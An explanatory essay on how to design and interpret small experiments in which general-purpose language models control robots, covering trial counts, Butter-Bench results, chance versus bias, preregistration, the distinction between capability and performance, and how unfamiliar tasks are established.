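# What small robot experiments can show about AI models that were not trained for the task

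## What these experiments are and why they are small

General-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini take in text and images and produce text. Their makers did not build them specifically for robots, but researchers now connect them to robot arms, wheeled bases and humanoids, real or simulated, and measure whether they can carry out physical tasks. An AI model that controls a robot is called an embodied agent. These measurements are useful both for improving industrial automation and for assessing the risk of misuse. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) mentions the possibility that malicious users could have robots produce dangerous chemical or biological agents.

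Most of these experiments are small. A model commonly gets five to twenty attempts at each task, so readers have to judge how much the result reflects the model and how much it reflects the conditions on the day of the test.

### How a language model drives a robot

Leet and colleagues used a fairly typical set-up. Their robot has two arms, with one camera above the table and one on each wrist. At the start, software sends the model an instruction (to stack some bowls, for example), a description of how to operate the robot, and the first pictures. The model reasons about these and picks an action: move the arms, declare the task done, or give up. A move consists of seven numbers per arm, three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for how far it opens. The software calculates which joint angles would put the gripper there (inverse kinematics), trims any command that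 exceeds the arm's limits, and runs the motors. It then sends back new pictures and joint readings, and the model picks its next action. The loop ends when the model stops it, the model has taken 40 actions, or the hardware faults.

The software around the model is called the harness. It passes the model observations, offers it tools, carries out its actions and sets its limits, and research groups build it differently. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the model the full text of each attempt but only the two latest rounds of images. If the model chose a target the robot couldn't reach, the harness returned an error message and the robot didn't move. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jia, Lin and colleagues let the model write and run its own programs during a task, for instance to compute an object's position from a depth image, and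 allowed it up to two hours. Such choices affect the score. In their survey of the field, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), Qin, Wu and colleagues write that what such a robot can do depends on the model and also on the tools, observations and feedback around it.

Harnesses differ most in the control interface, the level at which the model commands the robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several levels in *Claude plays robotics*. At the lowest, the model set the torque of each motor directly. At intermediate levels it wrote controller code or trained a controller from scratch, and at the highest it gave steering instructions to a ready-made controller that handled the joints. Speed is a large part of why the level matters. By their estimate, real-time control of a legged robot's joints takes roughly 83 commands a second, and a language model without extended reasoning produces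 one every two and a half to five seconds. They paused the simulator between commands so that slowness would not decide the result, but a real robot can't be paused while it is falling.

A language model therefore often plans while something faster moves the joints. The faster part is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that has learned from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. This training takes a lot of data. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used over 37,000 hours of recorded motion from 16 kinds of robot. Dividing the work this way isn't always necessary, though. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra choose every motion target itself, with only geometric software between it and the simulated arms. It succeeded in only 22.48% of trials on average across 42 tasks, but it ranked above all 40 robot-trained systems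 on the public leaderboard.

A trial is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. The success rate is the share of trials a system would pass in the long run if the conditions stayed fixed. An experiment can only estimate this rate from the share of its own trials that the system passed. An off-distribution task differs from what the model trained on in its goal, its observations, its control interface, the robot's body or the physics. A task can be off-distribution in only some of these respects. For example, delivering a package is a common topic in a language model's training data, but controlling a disc-shaped wheeled robot with a laser scanner to do it presumably is not.

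### Why trial counts stay low

Leet and colleagues ran 20 trials per task for each model setting. Jia and colleagues ran ten for most tasks and five for folding a towel. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practises a task five times on a simulated humanoid and is then scored on ten scenes. *ManipScope* (2026), a test of object handling that includes some of the strongest current models, uses five fixed starting conditions per scene. Such small numbers are not unusual in robotics. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that practical constraints often limit manipulation studies to between 10 and 60 trials.

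Some studies are more careful and run more trials. *Rho* (2026) reports 30 trials per task for each of its models. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one team that runs 50 hardware trials for every combination of task, system and condition, and suggests that about 100 would be better.

The total number of trials can still be large. Leet and colleagues ran 1,800 trials on physical arms, testing nine models in a total of fifteen settings on six tasks, but each combination of setting and task got only 20 trials.

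These experiments are small partly because they take people's time. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), somebody still prepares the scene by hand before every attempt in most real-robot tests, and rigorous protocols still use human raters to judge the outcome. In *Rho*'s protocol, the operator returns the robot and every object to the chosen starting state, watches for danger, and stops the run if further motion could break something. One robot can also run only one trial at a time, whereas a thousand copies of a written exam for a language model can run at once.

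None of this is prohibitive with a fast controller. *RoboDojo* (2026), the benchmark from which several of these studies take their tasks, timed a VLA through 180 physical trials in 202 minutes, including resets, which is a little over a minute each. Jia and colleagues instead had a language model control an arm. Turning six dice to show the same number took it 37.9 minutes on average and $21.07 in model fees, so its ten trials took more than six hours and cost about $210. A hundred trials would have taken most of two working weeks. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but much of the gap does come from waiting for the model. Mean times fell by more than half when Jia and colleagues grouped actions together and consulted the model less often. Slowness can also change what gets tested. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) ran Gemini 4 Argon at medium reasoning effort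 because its responses at high effort were too slow for a large batch.

Hardware damage and overheating also limit the number of trials. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their real-robot tests of GPT-6 Astra after 33 recorded trials because it repeatedly issued unsafe commands and damaged equipment. *RoboPSer* (2026), a study of robot hands that spin pens, cut some conditions from 50 trials to between 10 and 40 to limit wear and overheating. In tests by Leet and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon reasoned for so long between moves that an arm, probably straining against gravity in an awkward pose, occasionally overheated, which ended the trial.

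Simulation avoids wear on the robot and the need to reset between trials. This let Zhang and colleagues run 2,100 trials of GPT-6 Astra. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) used simulation to run 100 trials per scenario when they tested the safety of Claude models in a robot body. Running the model still costs money, so Zhang and colleagues cut another model, DeepSeek-Flash, to ten trials per task. Paxton (2026), who writes about robotics, quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", since it takes so long to get a clear signal once models do fairly well.

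### Butter-Bench, a worked example

In October 2025 Andon Labs, a company that had previously used language models to run vending machines, published a robot test small enough to examine in full. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could run an office errand, fetching the butter and bringing it to someone.

The robot was a TurtleBot 4, a low wheeled machine built on an iRobot base, with a stereo camera, a laser scanner and software that maps a building, plans paths and avoids obstacles. It has no arms. Sharrock and colleagues chose a robot this simple because it needs no VLA, which let them focus the test on the planner. The model could drive a set distance, rotate, wait, dock, undock, check the battery, take a photo, look at a map with a grid, navigate to coordinates on that map, and exchange messages with people over Slack, an office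 chat service. Each step followed a loop of observing, reasoning and acting.

The robot had six tasks. In Search, it had to leave its dock, reach the building's exit and find the delivered packages. In Infer, it had to work out which package probably held the butter; one was a paper bag marked with a snowflake and a note to keep it refrigerated. In Absence, it went to a person's marked location and had to notice that they were no longer there and ask where they were. In Wait, it had to stay until the recipient confirmed taking the butter. In Plan, it had to cover a long route in moves of no more than four metres each. In the last task, end-to-end (E2E), it had to complete the whole delivery and return to the dock within 15 minutes, without the four-metre limit.

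Every model attempted every task five times. Three people also controlled the same robot, using a web page with the same tools. They did not know the tasks or the layout beforehand. The table shows how many of the five trials each model passed, while the row for people gives percentages.

| | Search | Infer | Absence | Wait | Plan | E2E | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
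| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Sharrock and colleagues also report the models' scores as percentages, which makes the scores look more precise than they are. Each model had five trials per task, so a single success changes its score on a task by 20 points. The gap between the top two averages, 40% and 37%, comes from one successful trial.

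All six models in the table date from 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. Andon Labs still lists Butter-Bench on its site, but no later run appears to be public. The closest substitute is Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a test of spatial reasoning in which models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. Gemini 4 Carbon ties the human score of 0.586 on that test. Evidence from robots also suggests that models have improved. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1, second in the table above, could not complete the study's robot dog tasks on its own. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did everything the human teams had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. By November, general language models held first and second place on Playground's index of robot control (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*,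 2026). Butter-Bench is still useful here for its design and arithmetic, which are not out of date.

### Chance and bias

A model that would pass half its trials in the long run will, by chance alone, pass one or none of five trials about 19% of the time. Chance affects larger experiments too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise. Running more trials remedies this, provided they do not all share the same accidental conditions.

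Bias is an error that pushes the trials in one direction, so running more of them only gives a more precise wrong answer. For example, one of Leet and colleagues' tasks was to stand bottles upright, and in 180 trials across nine models the robot stood up one bottle six times and never two. But the bottles lay so far from the robot's base that the arm was almost straight when it reached them, which left few ways to grip, and the interface let the gripper tilt only about 34 degrees either way. Leet and colleagues say this set-up made the task unusually hard. Six in 180 is quite informative about success in that exact arrangement, but it doesn't settle whether the models can stand up a bottle in general. An artefact of the test setting is a result that comes from the interface, scoring, time limit, room or procedure rather than the ability under test, and it can raise a model's score as easily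 as lower it.

It can be hard to tell whether a result came from chance or from the test setup. Claude Opus 4.1 passed three of its five Plan trials, the best score of any model on that task, and Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept picking points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring walls, and repeated failed moves let the robot drift around a corner until it was within four metres of the kitchen. If that drift was a fluke, fifty more trials would have lowered the 60% score. If the corridor tends to guide a robot around the corner even when its moves fail, fifty more trials would have confirmed the score, but it would still be weak evidence of planning. Someone would have to examine the robot's paths to tell which explanation is right.

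## Stating the claim before running the test

Claude Opus 4.1 passed three of five Plan trials. This shows that the model could get this particular robot to the kitchen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would do so or whether it can plan a route. Until experimenters choose a claim, they can't work out how many trials to run or what to hold fixed. If they choose it after the test, they may be tempted to pick whichever claim fits the results.

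Researchers mostly use tests of embodied agents to support one of the five claims below.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task at least once | One clean, unaided success | Strictly, no number of failures; many failures only show that success is rare under those conditions |
| It succeeds at a given rate | Enough trials, under the conditions the claim names, to give a confidence interval that fits the claimed rate and is narrow enough to be useful | A confidence interval that excludes the claimed rate |
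| It beats another system | A difference too large to put down to chance, with both systems facing the same scenes under fair settings | An interval for the difference that lies wholly on the other side of zero |
| It cannot do the task | Repeated failure at a solvable task, with adequate information and controls, that persists after the experimenter removes each suspected artefact | One clean, unaided success |
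| It lacks a general trait, such as "practical intelligence" | Low scores on several different tests of the trait, along with adequate scores on the other skills those tests require | Good scores on other sound tests of the trait; tracing the failures to some other skill removes the support |

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%.

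These claims need very different numbers of trials. A single trial can be enough to show that a task is possible. *Physical AI* gives a 95% interval with a lower bound of 83.2% for a system that passes 20 out of 20 trials, so a perfect record of that length doesn't establish 90% reliability. Comparing two systems can take many more trials. Telling a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials of each system, given an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

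A model can also be capable of a task without doing it reliably. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of tests for language models, mentions an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which the best scores came from responses that the models rarely gave. A model that succeeds so rarely is close to useless in a factory, but its rare successes may be what matters to someone assessing misuse, since a malicious user can try again.

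### Why one success can outweigh many failures

A system can do a task if it succeeds under at least one set of conditions, and it can't if it fails under all of them. One success therefore proves that it can. A failure is evidence only about the conditions of that trial, and even repeated failures under the same conditions may not be conclusive, because a system that succeeds in one trial in ten will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time.

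"Conditions" covers many things, including some the experimenter can't see. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding system that passed 13 of 20 trials from four starting arrangements. After a reorganisation of the lab, the system failed all eight further trials from the same arrangements. A system with a 65% success rate has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of failing eight trials in a row, so something in the room had almost certainly changed. A team that ran its first trials after the reorganisation might well have concluded that the system couldn't fold shirts.

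With a language model, the conditions also include elicitation, which is the effort put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, practice, retries or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by the evaluator METR on certain agentic tasks, where changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), on the governance of AI for cyberattacks, likewise treats a developer's evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and asks developers to publish the conditions with the evaluation.

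A success must also be unaided and clean. "Unaided" means that nobody nudged the robot or gave a hint. "Clean" means that the trial met the whole success rule, and not through luck or a loophole. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the problem of luck by imagining a model that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any answer, so in the weakest sense it "can" do anything that a language model can do in text.

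A single success is therefore stronger evidence when luck is less likely to have produced it. Butter-Bench's Infer task offered three packages, so a model that picked one at random would be right a third of the time. A robot that drove at random would almost never deliver the butter and return to its dock within 15 minutes.

### Performance, competence and trying

Cognitive scientists have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1960s, when the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, using examples from infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when psychologists showed them puppet shows that required no motor control, they stared longer at objects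 that floated without support. They apparently expected things to fall, but their behaviour with toys had hidden it. Similarly, a robot that drops a cup may have a poor gripper interface but a good model of what happens to dropped cups.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction, questioning whether a success reflects real competence but taking failures at face value. They call the second habit "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that failure on a test of some competence always means that the system lacks it. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a competent model fail.

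A model can fail a test of a competence it has because the test makes an extra demand unrelated to that competence. Hu and Frank tested whether language models track grammar by asking them which of two sentences was better English and by comparing the probabilities they assigned to the sentences. The probabilities often showed better grammar than the answers did. A second cause is limited computation. The same model can fail a problem when it is allowed little reasoning and solve it when allowed more, which matters for robots because experimenters often cut reasoning short to keep the robot moving. The last cause is interference inside the network. For example, a model may have learned a general method for arithmetic but still be disrupted by answers it memorised earlier.

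Harding and Sharadin go further and define capability itself. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, they hold that a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which, across many instances of the task, it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained by its being directed at the task. Prompts, tools and the rest of the harness usually count as background conditions. Because the definition requires only one favourable set of conditions, a model that fails under a bad prompt may still have the capability.

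Saying that a model is "trying" to do a task need not imply that it has a mind. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the experimenter changes something relevant to the task and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. On the Infer task, moving the butter and the refrigeration note to another package should change the robot's choice, while turning the packages slightly should not. This also exposes coincidental success, like that of someone who can't spot a forgery but gets a perfect score by memorising which vases in the test are forged.

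In Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues report that Llama 4 Maverick refused some tasks, saying it had no arms, although its instructions explained what kind of robot it controlled. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, those trials were not attempts, so they are weak evidence of whether the model would have succeeded if it had tried. An office manager choosing a delivery robot would count them as failures. Both readings are legitimate, but they support different claims, the first about what the model can do in general and the second about what it does as deployed.

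An experimenter who throws out non-attempts could also throw out embarrassing failures. Harding and Sharadin's protocol therefore requires experimenters to record the test for an attempt beforehand. They worked out their behavioural test only for text-based language models, and left open what the right test would be for systems, such as robots, that have a language model as one component.

### Can every failure be excused?

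The main objection is that this seems to make it impossible to show that a model can't do a task. Someone who believes in the model can always blame a failure on something else, such as the camera, the prompt or the gripper.

The objection can be answered by setting a standard of evidence for excuses. Anyone who proposes an artefact has to name it, remove it and show that the result changes. Millière and Rathkopf supply the two parts of this standard. A demand is genuine only if it degrades performance, and it is auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Independence matters because some "fixes" do the task for the model. Giving the robot a list of waypoints would surely raise its Plan score, but only by removing the planning.

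Some excuses for a failure turn out to be right when tested. One study found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences. The excuse that chimpanzees fail to learn language because they can't pronounce English turned out to be wrong. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language instead, and he learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone points out that the failure became much stronger evidence once the vocal tract could no longer explain it.

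The robot in Leet and colleagues' experiment almost never stood a bottle up, possibly because the bottles lay near the limit of the arm's reach. This explanation would be fairly easy to test by moving the bottles closer to the base, letting the gripper tilt further, and running the trials again. If the robot still almost never stood one up, then reach and tilt were not the main problem, and the case for a capability limit would be stronger.

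Failing a fair test still does not prove that a system cannot do the task. Firestone's example of a difference that survived fair testing was judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed about six examples, while the best image-recognition network that Kim and colleagues trained was not significantly above chance after a million. Kim and colleagues took this to show a fundamental weakness in feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction only. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later found that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. Those particular networks did fail, but the broader claim that feedforward networks cannot do such tasks now looks doubtful.

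A claim of inability should name the model, the harness and the effort allowed, and apply only to those conditions. For example, *CHASE* (2026), a study of how embodied agents acquire skills, limits its conclusions to "the evaluated scenes, skill scopes, and budgets".

### When the claim is about a trait

A trait such as intelligence can't be observed directly, so a claim about one also depends on the test's construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about the trait the test is named for. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Only 53.4% of all the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

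Butter-Bench defines its trait, practical intelligence, very broadly as "the ability to navigate the messiness of the physical world". Sharrock and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Robert Sternberg. They read the models' reasoning, sorted the failures into five groups (using tools, spatial reasoning, social understanding, interpreting images and making small movements) and found that different models struggled with different ones. Two models can therefore get the same low score for unrelated reasons. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such components separately.

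The Absence task produced a solid result, but the explanation given for it is doubtful. All six models failed all five trials and all the human operators passed, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sharrock and colleagues suggest that the models lack "the contextual awareness to recognize implicit social cues". But to pass, a model also had to reach the right spot and recognise from the camera that nobody was there. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the model in words that the person's desk is empty. If the model then asked where the person had gone, the original failure would be due to navigation or vision rather than a lack of social awareness.

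Even a better-designed task would not provide enough evidence for the trait claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classic requirements. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same trait rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that the scores can be told apart from those on tests of other traits. Testing six models on one benchmark can't establish either. Butter-Bench does support the narrower but still interesting claim that, with this harness and in this office, these models usually failed at errands that people nearly always completed.

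### What to write down first

Preregistration means putting a dated plan on record before the data exist. For a small robot experiment, the plan needs to state the claim, what counts as success, how many trials to run, when to stop, and what to exclude.

Along with the claim, researchers should write down what they will conclude from each possible result. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived a pre-written statement for every outcome of its experiments, including failures, and never lowered a threshold after seeing data. "Undecided" should be one of the possible outcomes. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces a learned model of robot motion, gives "cannot be settled at this budget" as its registered verdict on one comparison. Many robot comparisons based on five trials should also be reported as undecided.

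The success rule has to settle ambiguous cases. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Of three researchers who watched, two thought it had failed and one thought it had succeeded. The paper recommends a rule that spells out the whole sequence, including placing the cup without tipping it. It also recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the rule and someone else score the trials, because a scorer who didn't write the rule is more likely to notice its gaps.

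Fixing the number of trials in advance matters because deciding when to stop based on the results so far can inflate the success rate. Suppose a model would pass half its trials, and a team plans to run ten. The chance that it passes at least eight is about 5.5%. If the team instead stops after five trials when at least four have passed, and otherwise runs all ten, the chance of reporting a success rate of 80% or more rises to nearly 20%. *Physical AI* describes sequential tests that permit early stopping because their calculations allow for repeated looks at the results. One of these saves up to 32% of trials. The team has to choose such a test at the start. Stopping for safety is different, and the plan should say when the operator will do it and how the report will count the unfinished trials.

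Whether to exclude a failed run depends on the claim. When an arm overheats because the model spent so long thinking, as happened in Leet and colleagues' tests, the whole system has failed, but perhaps not the model's choice of movements. The team can defensibly count or exclude such a run if it decides which to do before seeing which model benefits. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a trial of AI-written software, checked whether the test had run properly before checking whether the hypothesis held. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) never reran a valid result in search of a better one. When one of its test runs kept breaking down, the researchers recorded, before the fifth and last attempt, that another breakdown would count as missing data. The run broke down again, and they left that result missing.

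Researchers who register a prediction can still learn from a surprising result. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, a registered attempt to predict success rates missed by 29 percentage points on average, and the study reports it as a failure. The researchers then fixed their training procedure, registered a new test on 14 fresh configurations and reduced the average error to 11 points, compared with 30 for a naive prediction. The improvement would have meant very little if they had reanalysed the original data until the predictions fitted.

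For the Plan task, a registration could fit on half a page. The claim might be that a named model, with a named harness, completes the route in more than half of its trials. To succeed, the robot would have to reach the kitchen in time through moves of four metres or less, each aimed at a point it could reach, so drifting around a corner would not count. The team would run all 20 trials unless continuing became dangerous. It would replace a trial only if the robot or its mapping software broke down before the model's first command, and would list every replacement. Fifteen or more successes would support the claim, five or fewer would count against it, and anything in between would leave it undecided. A model with a true success rate of exactly one half would succeed fifteen or more times in only about 2% of such experiments.

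## Establishing how unfamiliar the task is to the model

Registering the success rule and the number of trials in advance doesn't show that a task is new to the model. Many small robot experiments are meant to show how a general model copes with a task it never trained to do, but it is hard to establish that the model never trained on the task when the developer doesn't disclose the training data. An experimenter can at least look at what kinds of data went into a specialised robot policy (a network that chooses the robot's motions). For example, Ye and colleagues break down GigaBrain-0.7's robot data by type and hours. The makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini publish no such breakdown.

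*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much undisclosed training could matter. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download, on LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does 40 household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. The model passed 1.6% of 2,000 trials. After it practised LIBERO tasks in simulation and was rewarded for successful attempts, its score rose to 74.4%. After this and some further robot training, its scores on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision had changed by an average of only 0.15 points. Someone who received the finished model without its training history would see an ordinary language model that was also good at controlling robot arms.

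In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% at its highest reasoning effort. The best model that Berman and colleagues tested a few months earlier completed 5.5% of its LIBERO trials when it moved the arm directly. The set-ups differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clearly large. It might come from better spatial reasoning or training to operate computers, both of which Tang and colleagues mention as possible factors, or from practice in robot simulators. We can't tell which from the score alone.

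The claim that a model was not trained for a task is usually an assumption. An experimenter can defend narrower statements, such as "we invented this task after the model's training ended" or "the developer reports no robot training", and readers can then judge how much each one rules out.

### Five kinds of unfamiliarity

Each way in which a task can be off-distribution, from its goal to its physics, can make a model fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. Suppose a test is meant to measure whether a model can plan how to clear a table:

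| What is unfamiliar | Example | How a good planner could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clear the table" includes putting the cutlery in one particular drawer | It puts the cutlery somewhere sensible that the success rule rejects |
| Form of the observations | A colour-coded depth map replaces the photograph | It misreads the colours and reaches for a cup that is further away |
| Control interface | The gripper's angles are in radians, about axes that nobody explained | It chooses the right cup but tilts the gripper the wrong way |
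| Robot body | The wrist is unusually wide | It knocks over the glass beside the cup |
| Physics or timing | The plates are on a conveyor belt that moves while the model reasons | By the time the arm moves, the plate has gone |

Berman and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast steer a four-legged robot towards a table marked with a large blue X. The camera image showed the table reflected in a glass door, and the model sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. The model had apparently understood the goal and recognised the table, but it misread the reflection.

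Problems with the body and the physics can be harder to spot. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and run programs) direct access to the software of simulated robots. They classified 413 failed trials by one agent, which ran on Claude Opus 5. In 140 of them, the agent used up its budget dealing with undocumented behaviour, such as a mobile base that shifted when the arm pushed against something. A human engineer new to that robot would presumably have lost time to the same behaviour. Tang and colleagues also report that their model often lacked knowledge of the robot it controlled, and that its success could depend considerably on how well the prompt described the robot.

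The evidence on timing is cleaner because experimenters can change timing alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 54 tasks in two versions in *Embodied First Exam*, a collection of 1,156 simulated robot tasks. The simulated world waited while the model reasoned in one version and kept moving in the other. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of the paused tasks and 17 of the moving ones, Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 and 4. Each model had only one attempt at each version, so chance probably explains some individual differences, but all three models did worse when the world kept moving. The paused version is the better test of whether a model can work out the right movements, while the moving version is more relevant to claims about deployed robots.

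### When familiarity flatters and when format misleads

A model may pass a test without the ability being tested if the task is more familiar than it appears, or fail despite having the ability if only the format is unfamiliar. Researchers found both errors in VLAs trained on LIBERO, where they knew exactly what the training demonstrations contained.

LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for small changes in where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe these changes as too subtle to see. They built a version with larger changes to the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, and ran 50 trials per task. OpenVLA and π0, two VLAs that had scored above 90% on the original benchmark, fell to zero when the objects' positions or the task changed. A newer VLA, π0.5, still had a 38% success rate on one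 group of tasks when the positions changed, but almost always failed when the task changed.

The fall to zero could have happened because the new versions were much harder or even impossible, so the policies' movements are better evidence that they had memorised their tasks. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it made nearly the same movement as before. This is hard to explain except as the replay of a learned motion. The changed tasks were also mostly possible, since Chu and colleagues later reported that Claude Opus 5 passed 87.0% of its trials on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and changed tasks, although it worked through a different interface.

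*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the opposite error. It tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change, most of which left the required task the same. Moving the outside camera cut π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%, and starting the arm in a different pose cut it to 6.6%. New background textures cut it only to 78.5%. A policy that can put a bowl on a stove from one camera angle has learned something about bowls and stoves, and a score of 15.8% from another angle may not reflect that.

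Retraining supports this interpretation for cameras. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned one VLA on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied conditions. Its score with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of those failures apparently came from a lack of varied views in training. Its score with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. After the extra training, moved cameras were no longer unfamiliar to that VLA. Whether LIBERO-Plus tests a VLA on unfamiliar conditions therefore depends on the VLA's training data.

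Rewording the instructions seemed to do relatively little harm. Fei and colleagues doubted that this showed a good grasp of language, so they gave one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction at all. It did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they asked the VLAs for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Rewording had made little difference because the VLAs were mostly not using the words. A small drop in score is evidence of robustness only if the system was using the part of the input that changed. To check this, an experimenter can change the input so that the correct action changes too, much as Harding and Sharadin propose for telling whether a model is attempting a task.

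These results are for 2025 policies, and some of the weaknesses have since shrunk. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% for a new policy on LIBERO-Plus, with π0.5 only 2.1 points behind.

### Inventing a task

The most direct way to guard against hidden familiarity is to invent a task. The experimenter first decides which ability to test, then designs a goal that requires it and searches for close equivalents in public benchmarks, games and textbooks. The rules and the solution should stay private until testing is over, and the instructions should explain any part of the format that the model couldn't work out for itself. Wang and colleagues, for example, state every convention that the agent can't infer. They also remove the original benchmarks' expert policies and demonstrations from the agent's workspace. Otherwise, a coding agent could find a solution by searching its files,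 even if the task was new to the model when the trial started.

Berman and colleagues invented a game because two of their standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, are common in the text that language models learn from. In their game, TwinFlipper, a model controls a set of pinball flippers and tries to maximise the time the ball spends above a certain height before it drops below the flippers. Hitting the ball as hard as possible works somewhat, but careful, controlled bounces keep it above that height for far longer. Most models had 35 trials in each combination of task and control method.

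All the models did badly when they chose each flipper action themselves, so that version of the task wasn't useful for comparing them. When the models instead wrote a program to control the flippers, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better than Opus 4 and 4.1. The newer models' first attempts were no better on average than the older models', and most of their advantage came from improving after they saw the results of earlier attempts. On an invented game, this is fairly good evidence of adaptation, since a memorised solution would have helped on the first attempt too.

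A third method required each model to train a small controller by trial and error. Claude Mythos Preview led on the two standard tasks, but only GPT-5.4 consistently produced a competent controller for TwinFlipper, the invented task. Choosing a model by its results on the familiar tasks would have meant choosing the wrong one for TwinFlipper. However, TwinFlipper is also more chaotic than a pendulum, and its objective is harder to turn into a reward. Either difference could explain the change in ranking, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview had memorised the standard tasks.

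An invented task is rarely entirely new. TwinFlipper's rules were new, but pinball, bouncing balls and Python programs were not. Berman and colleagues could reasonably say that no model had seen the game before, but the models' training may still have helped prepare them for it.

### Matching familiar and new versions

An invented task may just be harder than a familiar one, so a better comparison uses two matched versions of the same task. The experimenter changes one thing and keeps the scene, robot, interface, starting state and run limits the same. The difference in score then estimates the effect of that change.

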